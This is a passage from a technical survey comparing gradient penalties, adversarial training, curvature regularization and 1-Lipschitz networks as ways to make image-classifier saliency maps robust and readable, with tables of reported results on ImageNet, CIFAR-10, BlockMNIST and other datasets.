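| Gradient penalty | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
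| PGD-7, radius 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| PGD-7, radius 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

Compared with adversarial training at the usual radius of 8/255, the penalty gave much higher clean accuracy and took less than half the training time. But adversarial training at a radius of 2/255 beat it on all three accuracies, so the penalty's advantage here was speed. On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 took 34 hours with the penalty and 20 without it. The right class was among the penalized network's top five guesses for 47 per cent of photographs attacked at 2/255, compared with 10 per cent for the ordinary network. At 8/255, the penalized network's figure fell to 4 per cent.

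### Early evidence that the gradients become readable

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the penalty for readability as well as robustness. They objected to SmoothGrad and similar methods because smoothing a map may hide a network's sensitivity to background pixels. Their alternative was to remove that sensitivity through training. They used small convolutional networks and three small-image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST).

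The penalized networks resisted single-step attacks designed for other networks, and often resisted large ones better than adversarially trained networks did. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks designed for them. Those attacks also fooled all the other networks, which suggests that the attacks' changes to the inputs weren't specific to one network.

To test this, Ross and Doshi-Velez showed 11 people images that attacks had altered until a network classified them as a chosen wrong digit. Each person saw 30 images and wrote down the two most plausible digits for each. For MNIST, their first choice was the attack's target for 16.4 per cent of the images made with a penalized network and 2.0 per cent of those made with an ordinary one. For SVHN, the figures were 46.3 and 40.0 per cent. On a looser measure that also counted second choices and images people found unrecognizable, the differences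 were larger but not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08). These attacks follow the gradient, so the results are indirect evidence that the gradient became more meaningful.

For their pictures of gradients, they used neither a logit nor the usual loss. They differentiated the cross-entropy between the network's output and a uniform guess over all K classes, which gives

Σ_i (p_i − 1/K)·∇z_i.

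This is a good choice because the weights add up to zero, which cancels any function common to all logits, and don't vanish when the network is confident. By eye, the penalized networks' gradients were smoother and made more sense than those of ordinary networks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients were only slightly better. Ross and Doshi-Velez make no quantitative claim about this, and their adversarial training used a single attack step and mixed attacked images with clean ones, so their pictures can't show that the penalty gives more readable gradients than PGD training.

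They also found that the penalty can be too strong. As they varied the penalty's weight, the readability of the gradients tended to rise and fall with robust accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues later measured a similar peak on CIFAR-10.

### The ImageNet comparison

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a Swin-B transformer and compared it with a leading recipe for adversarial training. They minimized

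0.8·loss(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇loss(x)‖_1,

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Dividing by 0.8 gives the penalty a weight of 1.5·ε/σ, so to first order the network trained against attacks of 6/255 rather than 4/255. Training started from an ordinary pretrained network and lasted 100 epochs.

The table gives robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a set of attacks by Croce and Hein that includes one that doesn't use gradients. To calculate the edge correlation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the logarithm of each map with the logarithm of the photograph's edge strength, pixel by pixel, and averaged over 10,000 photographs.

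| | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | PGD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 84.19 | 77.78 | 77.20 |
| Robust accuracy, 1/255 (%) | 0.00 | 72.04 | 72.46 |
| Robust accuracy, 2/255 (%) | 0.00 | 66.20 | 67.38 |
| Robust accuracy, 4/255 (%) | 0.00 | 51.58 | 56.12 |
| Edge correlation, logit gradient | −0.451 | +0.563 | +0.563 |
| Edge correlation, loss gradient | −0.443 | +0.568 | +0.569 |
| Network passes per batch | 2 | 5 | 8 |
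| Seconds per batch | 0.75 | 1.85 | 2.94 |

The penalized network reached 92 per cent of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy without seeing an attacked image during training. This robustness seems to be real, because doubling the number of attack steps hardly changed the result, and attacks computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the penalized network less often than attacks computed on the penalized network itself. We wouldn't expect that second result if the penalized network's gradients were misleading.

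The gradients of the two robust networks also looked alike, and both resembled the photograph. The logit gradient and the loss gradient gave the same result, which makes it more credible because each can be misleading in a different way. The negative correlation for the ordinary network means that its gradient was largest in flat areas such as sky. Natural photographs vary little from pixel to pixel there, which fits the explanation that ordinary training leaves slopes in place where the images don't vary.

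The equal correlations don't prove that the two sets of maps are equally good. A network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained directly to align its logit gradient with edges scored 0.606 but had a robust accuracy of only 35 per cent. They didn't test faithfulness, and they didn't use the penalized network's gradients to turn photographs into other classes, as Tsipras and colleagues had done with adversarially trained networks. They plotted ten-step attacks on both robust networks, and in both cases the changes resembled the photograph, though less than the gradients did.

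Clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points with the penalty and by 7.0 with PGD-3 training. This suggests that most of the loss comes from making the network less sensitive, by either method. A stronger penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, raised robust accuracy to 52.5 per cent but lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2 per cent.

On CIFAR-10, with attacks of radius 8/255, a penalized ResNet-18 had 77.7 per cent clean accuracy and 39.6 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 69.8 and 42.1 per cent for adversarial training. The penalty's advantage in clean accuracy may be due more to a weak baseline, since Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network reached 83.7 per cent at the same radius, although with a different architecture.

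### Why the activation function matters

Earlier attempts to use the penalty on large datasets had given disappointing results. To find out why, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with a smooth function, either GeLU or SiLU. This destroyed its accuracy, so they fine-tuned it for three epochs, along with an unmodified copy. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either the penalty or PGD-3.

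| Activation | Penalty, clean (%) | Penalty, robust (%) | PGD-3, clean (%) | PGD-3, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points in networks trained with the gradient penalty, but by only one point in networks trained adversarially. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on a penalty that contains this gradient is not guaranteed to work.

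The toy network shows how a gradient penalty can fail. If its one ReLU has a bias b, A's logit is 4·max(0, x_1 − x_2 + b) + x_2. At the image (0.6, 0.5), the logit gradient is (4, −3) for every b above −0.1 and (0, 1) for every b below it. Lowering b far enough would make this gradient much smaller, but its derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides of the jump, so it gives training no signal to lower b. (A penalty on the loss gradient still depends on b through the class probabilities.) With a smooth activation, the unit switches off gradually, so training does get a signal. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it evaluates the loss at another image, which may lie beyond the kink, and needs only first derivatives with respect to the weights.

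Finlay and Oberman did make ReLU networks more robust, which seems to contradict this, but their shortcut also evaluates the loss at a second image, and their ImageNet network had little robustness against large attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues claim only that the penalty fails on ReLU networks at the strength needed to match adversarial training. They add that even smooth networks failed without an adaptive optimizer such as Adam and a very low initial learning rate, which are needed because the size of the gradient changes drastically in the first training steps.

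### Remaining differences from adversarially trained gradients

The penalized network's gradients are less sparse than the adversarially trained network's, which have more values very close to zero. Nearly all of the difference is in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspect this is because camera sensors often sample green differently from red and blue, but they couldn't test the idea without unprocessed photographs. Doubling the penalty on the green channel slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

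The adversarially trained network has a large loss gradient on nearly all the photographs it misclassifies, while the penalized network often has a small one. The loss gradient gives the logit gradients large weights when the network is wrong, so a small loss gradient means that small changes to the pixels would barely move the logits toward the correct answer. A gradient map of such an image may not help much in explaining the mistake.

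The penalized and PGD-trained networks differ most away from the photograph. At the photograph, their loss gradients have the same average Euclidean length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. Along the path of an attack, the penalized network's gradient grows faster than the PGD-trained network's. This is expected, because the penalty constrains the gradient only at the training images, while PGD training also lowers the loss at points around them. The penalized network's gradient may therefore be readable at a photograph but not over the many gradient steps needed to produce images, where the PGD-trained network probably has an advantage.

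Penalizing the gradient at attacked images might close this gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the adversarially trained network this way for one epoch, which raised its robust accuracy from 56.1 to 56.5 per cent. But this method requires generating attacks again, which gives up the savings in computation.

### Is one attack step cheaper?

Single-step adversarial training needs one fewer pass per batch than double backpropagation. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it to train a Swin Transformer, with random starting points for the attacks, the network collapsed around epoch 43 of a 100-epoch run, while the penalized network never did. At epoch 57, the adversarially trained network classified 52 per cent of images correctly under the single-step attack used in training, but less than 10 per cent under a 100-step attack.

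Just before the collapse, though, the single-step network was only 0.8 points less robust than the penalized one, so someone who tests robustness regularly and stops training in time could get nearly the same result with less computation. The gradient penalty's main advantage over single-step training is that it is more dependable. Aggarwal and colleagues succeeded with single-step training at small radii, which suggests that it may be enough when readable gradients are the only aim, but they used smaller datasets.

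### Curvature and stability

If δ is a small change to the image, the gradient of a function f changes by approximately H·δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of f's second derivatives. The length of this change is at most

‖H‖·‖δ‖,

where ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. A function with low curvature therefore has similar gradients at similar images, and their saliency maps are similar too.

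This doesn't show whether the maps are readable. The linear two-pixel model with weights (1, 3) has no curvature, so its gradient is perfectly stable, but penalizing the output's curvature cannot remove the slope at its useless second pixel.

A penalty on the curvature of the loss can. The Hessian of the squared error in this model is 2·w·wᵀ, whose largest eigenvalue is 2·(1² + 3²) = 20. Deleting the useless weight lowers it to 2 without raising the error. The same happens with the cross-entropy loss. Where the logits are locally linear, its Hessian is

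Σ_i p_i·(∇z_i − g)·(∇z_i − g)ᵀ, with g = Σ_j p_j·∇z_j,

so it depends on the differences between the logit gradients. Lowering the curvature of the loss also discourages steep slopes, and a method that does this should make gradients more readable for the same reason as a penalty on their size.

#### Softplus

The simplest way to lower the output's curvature is to replace ReLU with the softplus function,

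softplus_β(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)),

whose second derivative is never larger than β/4. For large β it is almost a ReLU. With β = 10, the toy network's logit gradient is about (2.9, −1.9) at (0.6, 0.5) and (1.1, −0.1) at (0.4, 0.5), instead of jumping from (4, −3) to (0, 1). Satkiewicz's soft gates have a similar effect, but they change only the backward pass, while softplus changes the network's predictions too.

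Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, attacked saliency maps by altering an image so that its map resembled an unrelated target while the network's output stayed nearly constant. The attack differentiates the map, which requires second derivatives that a ReLU network doesn't provide, so they designed it with softplus and then tested it on the original ReLU network.

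Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues later trained networks to resist such changes (*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). A smaller β, a weight penalty and a Hessian penalty each made the maps change less when the input changed. Under random noise, the gradient maps of a ReLU network trained without any of these varied strongly and looked noisy, while those of a network trained with all three stayed fairly steady. This is evidence that the maps became more stable. If they also became more readable, the weight penalty may be the reason, because it shrinks slopes as well as curvature.

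#### CURE

CURE (curvature regularization) works on the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, developed it after studying how adversarial training changes the shape of the loss around an image. *The Dark Side* (2022), a paper on machine learning for chip design, gives the penalty as

‖∇loss(x + h·z) − ∇loss(x)‖²,

where z points along the loss gradient. It compares the gradients at two nearby images, so it needs no explicit Hessian.

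Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that CURE provides robustness comparable to adversarial training and call it an efficient alternative. On house numbers, attacks on a CURE network visibly changed the image to resemble another digit, as they do with adversarially trained networks. A penalty that only made gradients steadier would probably not do this, but a penalty on the curvature of the loss also discourages useless slopes. The evidence for readable gradients is still limited to a few examples on small images.

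#### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, control curvature layer by layer. For two functions of one variable, the second derivative of a(b(x)) is

a″(b(x))·b′(x)² + a′(b(x))·b″(x),

so the curvature of the whole depends on the slopes of its parts as well as their curvatures. They therefore use a more stable variant of softplus to limit curvature and a modified batch normalization, the step that rescales a layer's outputs, to limit slope. They report much lower curvature than in standard networks, more stable gradients, some added robustness and similar accuracy, at a fraction of the cost of adversarial training. If the accuracy holds up on large datasets, this is a better bargain than a gradient penalty for anyone who only needs stable maps.

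Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a measure from this work, ‖H‖ divided by the gradient's length, which bounds how much the gradient can change relative to its size. It averaged roughly 10,000 for the loss of their Swin Transformers with ordinary training, 2.15 with the gradient penalty and 2.17 with adversarial training. The gradient penalty therefore lowers relative curvature as much as adversarial training does, at least at the photographs, even though it has no curvature term. The ordinarily trained Swin Transformer also has smooth activations, so smooth activations alone don't guarantee low curvature or readable gradients.

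### Does the penalty miss some features?

In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) define a robust feature as one that contributes consistently to the output under slight changes in the input, whatever the class. They argue that penalizing the gradient of the true class's logit smooths the output only for that class, so the network can still rely on non-robust features through the logits of the other classes.

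The argument is correct, and the toy network shows that the gap can be very large. Subtracting the larger of the two logits from both makes A's logit 0 at every image the network assigns to A, so its gradient there is zero and the penalty has nothing left to reduce. But B's logit now has the gradient (−4, 4) at (0.6, 0.5), and the probabilities are unchanged, so the network is just as easy to attack.

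However, this objection applies to a penalty on the gradient of one logit. The loss gradient depends on all the logits and is still (−1.6, 1.6) after the subtraction, so the penalty that Ross and Doshi-Velez and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used would still penalize it. Yang and colleagues cite Ross and Doshi-Velez for the method they criticize, but analyse the logit version.

The paper's own method penalizes the size of Σ_i p_i·∇z_i, the average of the logit gradients weighted by the class probabilities. It was tested on BlockMNIST, in which every image contains a digit and an irrelevant pattern. Feature leakage was measured by computing integrated gradients on the pattern, which should ideally be zero. The robust accuracies are for PGD attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

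| Training | Leakage (lower is better) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 0.0 | 99.1 |
| Softplus | 3.53 | 0.0 | 98.5 |
| Hessian penalty | 4.26 | 0.0 | 98.5 |
| Logit-gradient penalty | 3.46 | 21.1 | 94.6 |
| Single-step adversarial | 3.32 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| PGD adversarial | 2.31 | 28.1 | 99.0 |
| Yang and colleagues' penalty | 2.26 | 29.4 | 93.1 |

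Lower curvature didn't reduce leakage much, and the Hessian penalty made it worse. This supports the view that controlling the output's curvature makes maps steadier but not more faithful. The logit-gradient penalty made the network considerably more robust but left most of the leakage, so robustness doesn't guarantee a faithful gradient. Yang and colleagues attribute the leakage after single-step adversarial training to that method's similarity to a gradient penalty. The trained network's robust accuracy of zero suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the training failed.

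Their leakage score depends on a single logit, which may favour their method. Subtracting log Σ_j exp(z_j) from every logit would make their penalty exactly zero without changing any probability, but it could change the leakage score. Some of their improvement may therefore come from the part of the logits that doesn't affect classification. It can't all come from there, because the network also became more robust.

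The logit-gradient penalty did reduce reliance on a misleading feature in another experiment. In CelebA-Hair, a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people are women, and an ordinary network often fails to recognize blond men. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 49.9 to 82.7 per cent, close to the 85.6 per cent achieved by Yang and colleagues' method, but lowered overall accuracy from 94.9 to 92.1 per cent. On Waterbirds, where the misleading feature is the land or water background, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 62.9 to 58.2 per cent. A gradient penalty discourages sensitivity to small pixel changes, but a network can be insensitive to those changes and still rely on a large, clear background.

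The table has no results for a penalty on the loss gradient. To first order, this penalty is the same as adversarial training, so it may well reduce leakage as PGD training does. Testing it on BlockMNIST would take little computation and settle whether the readable gradients it produces are also more faithful.

### Decorrelating features

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*, penalize correlations between features inside the network instead of the gradient's size. They argue that when several features contain the same information, the gradient spreads over all of them and the map becomes blurred. Their training loss is

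cross-entropy + 0.1·consistency + 0.01·decorrelation.

The consistency term masks the 25 per cent of input values with the smallest gradients and measures how much the network's prediction changes. The decorrelation term measures how far the features are from being uncorrelated and having equal variance. Before computing this term, the method whitens the features in groups of 64, rescaling them along their principal directions so that every direction has the same variance.

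Whitening doesn't obviously reduce noise. If two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the variances along their sum and difference directions are 1.8 and 0.2, so whitening multiplies the first direction by 0.75 and the second by 2.24. It amplifies the direction in which the data vary least, whereas a gradient penalty or a denoiser suppresses such directions. Later layers can compensate for this, but whitening alone doesn't remove useless slopes.

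On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the method reached 95.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.6 for ordinary training, 92.8 for an earlier method that only masks pixels with small gradients, and 81.4 for whitening alone. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, and by 1.6 on a bird dataset. Making the weight of the decorrelation term ten times smaller or larger changed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.1 points.

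The evidence about gradients is much thinner. Karkehabadi and colleagues show saliency maps that look more concentrated on the object, and they tested the maps on MNIST by removing pixels in order of saliency. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 5,353 for ordinary training, 4,459 for masking alone and 3,707 for SaliencyDecor. But each curve belongs to a different network, and a network can lose accuracy quickly because it is sensitive to missing pixels, even if its map is wrong. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would separate the two explanations. They also didn't compare their maps with the gradients of adversarially trained networks, so they haven't yet shown that SaliencyDecor can replace adversarial training.

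*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) masks input values for which the product of the value and its loss gradient is large, so that the network can't depend on a few sensitive pixels, and reports better robustness without adversarial training. SaliencyDecor does the opposite, teaching a network to ignore pixels that already have little influence, which should concentrate its gradient further. Masking the most influential pixels should instead spread the gradient over more of the image, which might make the network more robust but wouldn't necessarily make the gradient easier to read.

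## Do Lipschitz and orthogonality constraints work?

A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes at the training images, but some steepness can remain if it lowers the loss. A Lipschitz constraint sets a hard limit on the slope at every possible image. The limit alone doesn't make gradients readable, because it restricts their length and not their direction. Gradients are much more readable when the constraint is combined with a loss that rewards large outputs for the right class. On ImageNet, the gradients of a network trained this way matched human judgements of importance better than an adversarially trained network's gradients did, but changing photographs along them did not produce convincing members of other classes. Training such a network takes about as long as adversarial training.

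### Limiting the slope layer by layer

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images x and x′, so its gradient is never longer than 1. Nobody can check every pair, so designers limit each layer instead. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W lengthens the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W. If the activation functions don't lengthen differences either, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most

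‖W_1‖·‖W_2‖·…·‖W_L‖.

*Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) points out that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is typically a pessimistic bound on the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The bound is 4, but the two layers together leave both values unchanged, so the true constant is 1. A network constrained through this bound may therefore be much flatter than the limit requires, which makes it harder to separate the classes.

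The simplest way to satisfy the limit is spectral normalization, which divides W by its largest singular value. For example, it turns the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) into one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.25). The first direction passes unchanged, but the second shrinks to a quarter, and ten such layers would shrink it to about a millionth. The gradient in that direction shrinks by the same factor on its way back to the pixels.

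Orthogonalizing the matrix sets both singular values to 1, which in this case gives the identity matrix. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths, so no direction fades however many layers there are. A common way to compute it is the Björck iteration,

W ← 1.5·W − 0.5·W·Wᵀ·W,

which changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from the normalized matrix, the smaller singular value goes from 0.25 to 0.37, 0.53, 0.72, 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00 in six steps. Parseval networks, an earlier design, use the same formula with much smaller coefficients after each weight update, so their weights move towards orthogonality without necessarily reaching it. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the weights instead. This guarantees the limit, and the trained matrices end up close to orthogonal.

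Other parts of the network need changes too. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it discards information by setting negative values to zero. For example, it turns (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, into (0.3, 0), which has length 0.3. GroupSort avoids this by sorting the values within small groups. With groups of two, it turns (0.3, −0.4) into (−0.4, 0.3). Because it only reorders values, it preserves the length of both the input and the backward signal.

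Batch normalization can break the limit because it may multiply values by a large factor. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library for these networks, replaces it with a step that only centres the values. Ordinary residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which can double the difference between two inputs, so the library also has modified versions that stay 1-Lipschitz. Averaging the input and output instead of adding them is one way to do this.

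A 1-Lipschitz network provides a robustness guarantee with one forward pass. If the sign of its output f(x) decides the class, no change to the image with norm less than |f(x)| can alter the decision. Randomized smoothing needed 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph for its guarantee.

### Why a limit on length doesn't fix direction

Any network with a known Lipschitz constant becomes 1-Lipschitz if we divide its outputs by that constant. Its decisions stay the same, and its saliency maps change only in brightness. The two-pixel model from earlier sections, with weights (1, 3) and a useless second pixel, has a Lipschitz constant of √10. Dividing by √10 gives weights of about (0.32, 0.95), and the useless pixel is still three times as bright as the informative one.

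Orthogonal layers can even strengthen the response to useless directions. In the matrix example, the layer originally responded a quarter as strongly to the second value as to the first. Orthogonalization makes the two responses equal even if the second value hardly varies between training images, whereas a gradient penalty would reduce the response to it.

The limit becomes useful when the loss rewards large outputs. The slope's length is then a budget, and any part of it spent on a useless pixel is no longer available for the informative one. At the training image (1, 0), the two-pixel model's output is just its first weight. Suppose training minimizes the cross-entropy

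log(1 + exp(−τ·f(x))),

where τ, the temperature, multiplies the output. With τ = 1, the loss is 0.55 for the weights (0.32, 0.95) and 0.31 for (1, 0), so training has a clear reason to drop the second pixel. With τ = 100, the loss for (0.32, 0.95) is already about 10^−14, and training has almost no reason to change anything.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses temperature to trade off accuracy and robustness in 1-Lipschitz networks, with high temperatures favouring accuracy. This suggests that temperature also affects how readable the gradients are, so two networks with the same constraint could have very different saliency maps.

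### The optimal-transport loss

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use a loss based on optimal transport. Think of the images of class A as a pile of earth that has to be moved onto the images of class B. The optimal transport plan pairs the images so that the average distance moved is as small as possible. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, this distance equals the largest difference that any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve between its average over A and its average over B. The loss, called hKR (hinge Kantorovich–Rubinstein), is

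average of f over B − average of f over A + λ·average of max(0, m − y·f(x)),

where y is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The first two terms push the outputs for the two classes apart. They don't fix a threshold, since adding a constant to f leaves their difference unchanged. The last term, the hinge, penalizes every image whose output isn't at least m on the correct side of zero.

This loss only makes sense with the constraint, because without it a network could make the first two terms arbitrarily low by scaling up its outputs.

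Serrurier and colleagues prove two propositions about the function f that minimizes the loss. The first is that an image x of class A and its partner z in the transport plan satisfy

z = x − t·∇f(x)

for some t ≥ 0, so the gradient lies along the line between the two images. The second is that, if the classes are far enough apart,

x − f(x)·∇f(x)

lies exactly on the decision boundary. The gradient then gives the direction of the nearest successful attack, and the output gives its distance.

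An example with one point per class shows why. Let class A be the point (1, 0) and class B the point (−1, 0), with m = 1. The loss is lowest when f is 1 at A and −1 at B. The function must then fall by 2 over a distance of 2, so it has the maximum slope of 1 along the whole line between them. The gradient at A must therefore be (1, 0), because any slope in the second pixel would make it longer than 1. Starting from A, a step of length f(x) = 1 against the gradient reaches the boundary at (0, 0), and a step of length 2 reaches B.

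The second proposition requires m to be less than twice the smallest distance between the classes, but this condition is too weak. In the example, m = 3 satisfies it, yet outputs of 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B give the same loss as 1 and −1 while putting B on the wrong side of zero. For these two points, m has to be smaller than the distance between them.

The transport plan also gives a reason to expect the gradient to ignore backgrounds. Suppose the second pixel is a background unrelated to the class, A contains (1, 0) and (1, 1), and B contains (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). Pairing images with the same background gives a total distance of 4, while pairing those with different backgrounds gives about 4.5. The optimal plan therefore changes only the first pixel, and so does following the gradient.

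Real photographs almost never come in pairs with identical backgrounds. A cat photograph would be paired with a dog photograph taken somewhere else, so the difference between them would include the background. A network that perfectly minimized the loss on its training photographs could therefore have gradients that show backgrounds too. Real networks don't reach that minimum, so the propositions are more of a motivation than a description of trained networks.

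### Faithfulness and stability

Serrurier and colleagues trained constrained networks with GroupSort activations and Björck orthogonalization, and compared them with ordinary networks of similar size that used ReLUs, batch normalization and cross-entropy. On ImageNet, the constrained ResNet-50 reached 67 per cent accuracy, and a version with twice as many parameters (50 million) reached 70 per cent. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached 75 per cent. On photographs of cats and dogs, the constrained network reached 96 per cent and the ordinary one 98 per cent.

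The table gives results for saliency maps made from the absolute gradient of the output. muFidelity, the deletion test described earlier, replaced patches with either random values or zeros. Instability is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images. The results on CelebA portraits are for the label "mustache".

| Dataset | Network | muFidelity, random values | muFidelity, zeros | Instability (lower is better) |
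|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Constrained | 0.156 | 0.246 | 0.59 |
| | Ordinary | −0.001 | 0.034 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | Constrained | 0.244 | 0.325 | 0.51 |
| | Ordinary | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | Constrained | 0.091 | 0.121 | 0.58 |
| | Ordinary | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | Constrained | 0.240 | 0.147 | 0.60 |
| | Ordinary | 0.004 | 0.049 | 0.74 |

The constrained networks did better in every comparison, though only slightly on cats and dogs. Transport theory may explain why. In the two-point example, the slope is constant from one class to the other, so the gradient also predicts the effect of changes as large as deleting pixels, at least in that direction.

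Part of the improvement on ImageNet may come from the architecture. The constrained ResNet-50 replaces max-pooling, a known source of gradient noise, with smoother pooling that combines all the values in a window. The pooling change can't explain the results on the smaller images, where the ordinary networks had no max-pooling either.

Other tests were less favourable. When Serrurier and colleagues added the top-ranked pixels to a blank image on CelebA, the constrained network's saliency map did worst of six explanation methods. The mustache classifier also doesn't clearly support their description of the constrained networks' accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary ones. It found 86 per cent of mustaches, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary network, but it also reported a mustache on 24 per cent of faces without one, compared with 1 per cent. Only about 4 per cent of the portraits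 show a mustache, so roughly 13 per cent of the constrained network's positive answers were right, compared with 66 per cent for the ordinary network. Some of this difference comes from the networks' different thresholds for a positive answer.

The clearest comparison with adversarial training uses BlockMNIST, whose images pair a digit with an irrelevant pattern. Serrurier and colleagues counted how many of the top-ranked pixels fell on the pattern instead of the digit. For the top 5 per cent of pixels, the share was 42.5 per cent for an ordinary network and below 1 per cent for both the adversarially trained and the constrained network. For the top 20 per cent, it was 47.5 per cent for the ordinary network, 16.7 per cent for the adversarially trained one and 16.8 per cent for the constrained one. The constrained network therefore avoids feature leakage about as well as the adversarially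 trained one. This would be expected from the transport plan, because turning a 0 into a 1 in place alters the image less than changing both blocks would.

### Agreement with human maps

Serrurier and colleagues also compared their ImageNet networks' saliency maps with the human maps from ClickMe. A score of 1 means that a network's maps match people's maps as well as people's maps match each other.

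| Network | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match human maps | 77.0 | 0.44 |
| Constrained ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 0.54 |
| Constrained ResNet-50, 50 million parameters | 70.0 | 0.57 |

The constrained networks reportedly beat every other network in the comparison, more than 100 in all. Most of the other scores come from *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022), which tested 84 networks, including 13 trained to resist noise or adversarial attacks. The best of the 84 scored 0.38. However, a vision transformer that Fel and colleagues trained to match the human maps scored 0.73, well above the constrained networks.

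The adversarially trained network in the table had probably received only mild adversarial training. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), from which Fel and colleagues took robust networks, lists ResNet-50s with clean accuracies from 75.8 to 56.1 per cent. One of them, at 74.78 per cent, matches the table. A network that lost so little accuracy is a poor substitute for the strongly robust ones whose gradients people find most recognizable.

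Stronger adversarial training might not raise the score much, though. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked four ResNet-50s adversarially trained with different radii and found only moderate agreement between the attacks and the ClickMe maps. The attacks changed the surroundings at least as much as the object. A gradient can therefore be easy to read without highlighting the parts people consider important.

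A map can also score well on ClickMe for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. People mostly click near the centre, and a single average of all the human maps scored higher than half of the 84 networks. That average still scored lower than the best ordinary network, so it can't account for the constrained networks' scores. Smoothness is harder to rule out, since human maps are smooth and pixel noise lowers the correlation. Fel and colleagues shrank all the maps by a factor of 16 and found that more accurate networks still agreed less with people, so smoothing doesn't fix ordinary gradients. Repeating the constrained networks' comparison on shrunken maps would show how much of their lead comes from lower noise.

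### Following the gradient

In adversarially trained networks, following the gradient turns one object into another. Serrurier and colleagues got similar results on small images, where a 0 became a 5, and on portraits, where closed mouths opened. They argue that an attack on such a network is therefore an explanation of what would have to change in the image for the network to decide differently.

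The portraits are weaker evidence for this than they seem. According to the second proposition, a step of f(x) times the gradient reaches the decision boundary, but the published examples use steps 5 to 20 times as long. Either these networks are far from the theoretical minimum, or the decision changes long before a person would notice a change in the picture, in which case the shortest attack would still be an ordinary adversarial example.

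Serrurier and colleagues describe their ImageNet results as less clear and acknowledge in an appendix that the network doesn't produce significant changes of class. They suspect the reason is that a transport plan is hard to define for every pair of 1,000 classes. Their propositions also don't cover this case, since they concern two classes and the ImageNet network uses a modified loss that weights the other 999 classes by their outputs. Synthesizing an image for a given class worked better, producing recognizable goldfish and butterflies where the ordinary network produced noise. The gradients therefore contain information about the classes, but on large photographs they fail the class-change test that adversarially trained networks pass.

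### Is averaging still useful?

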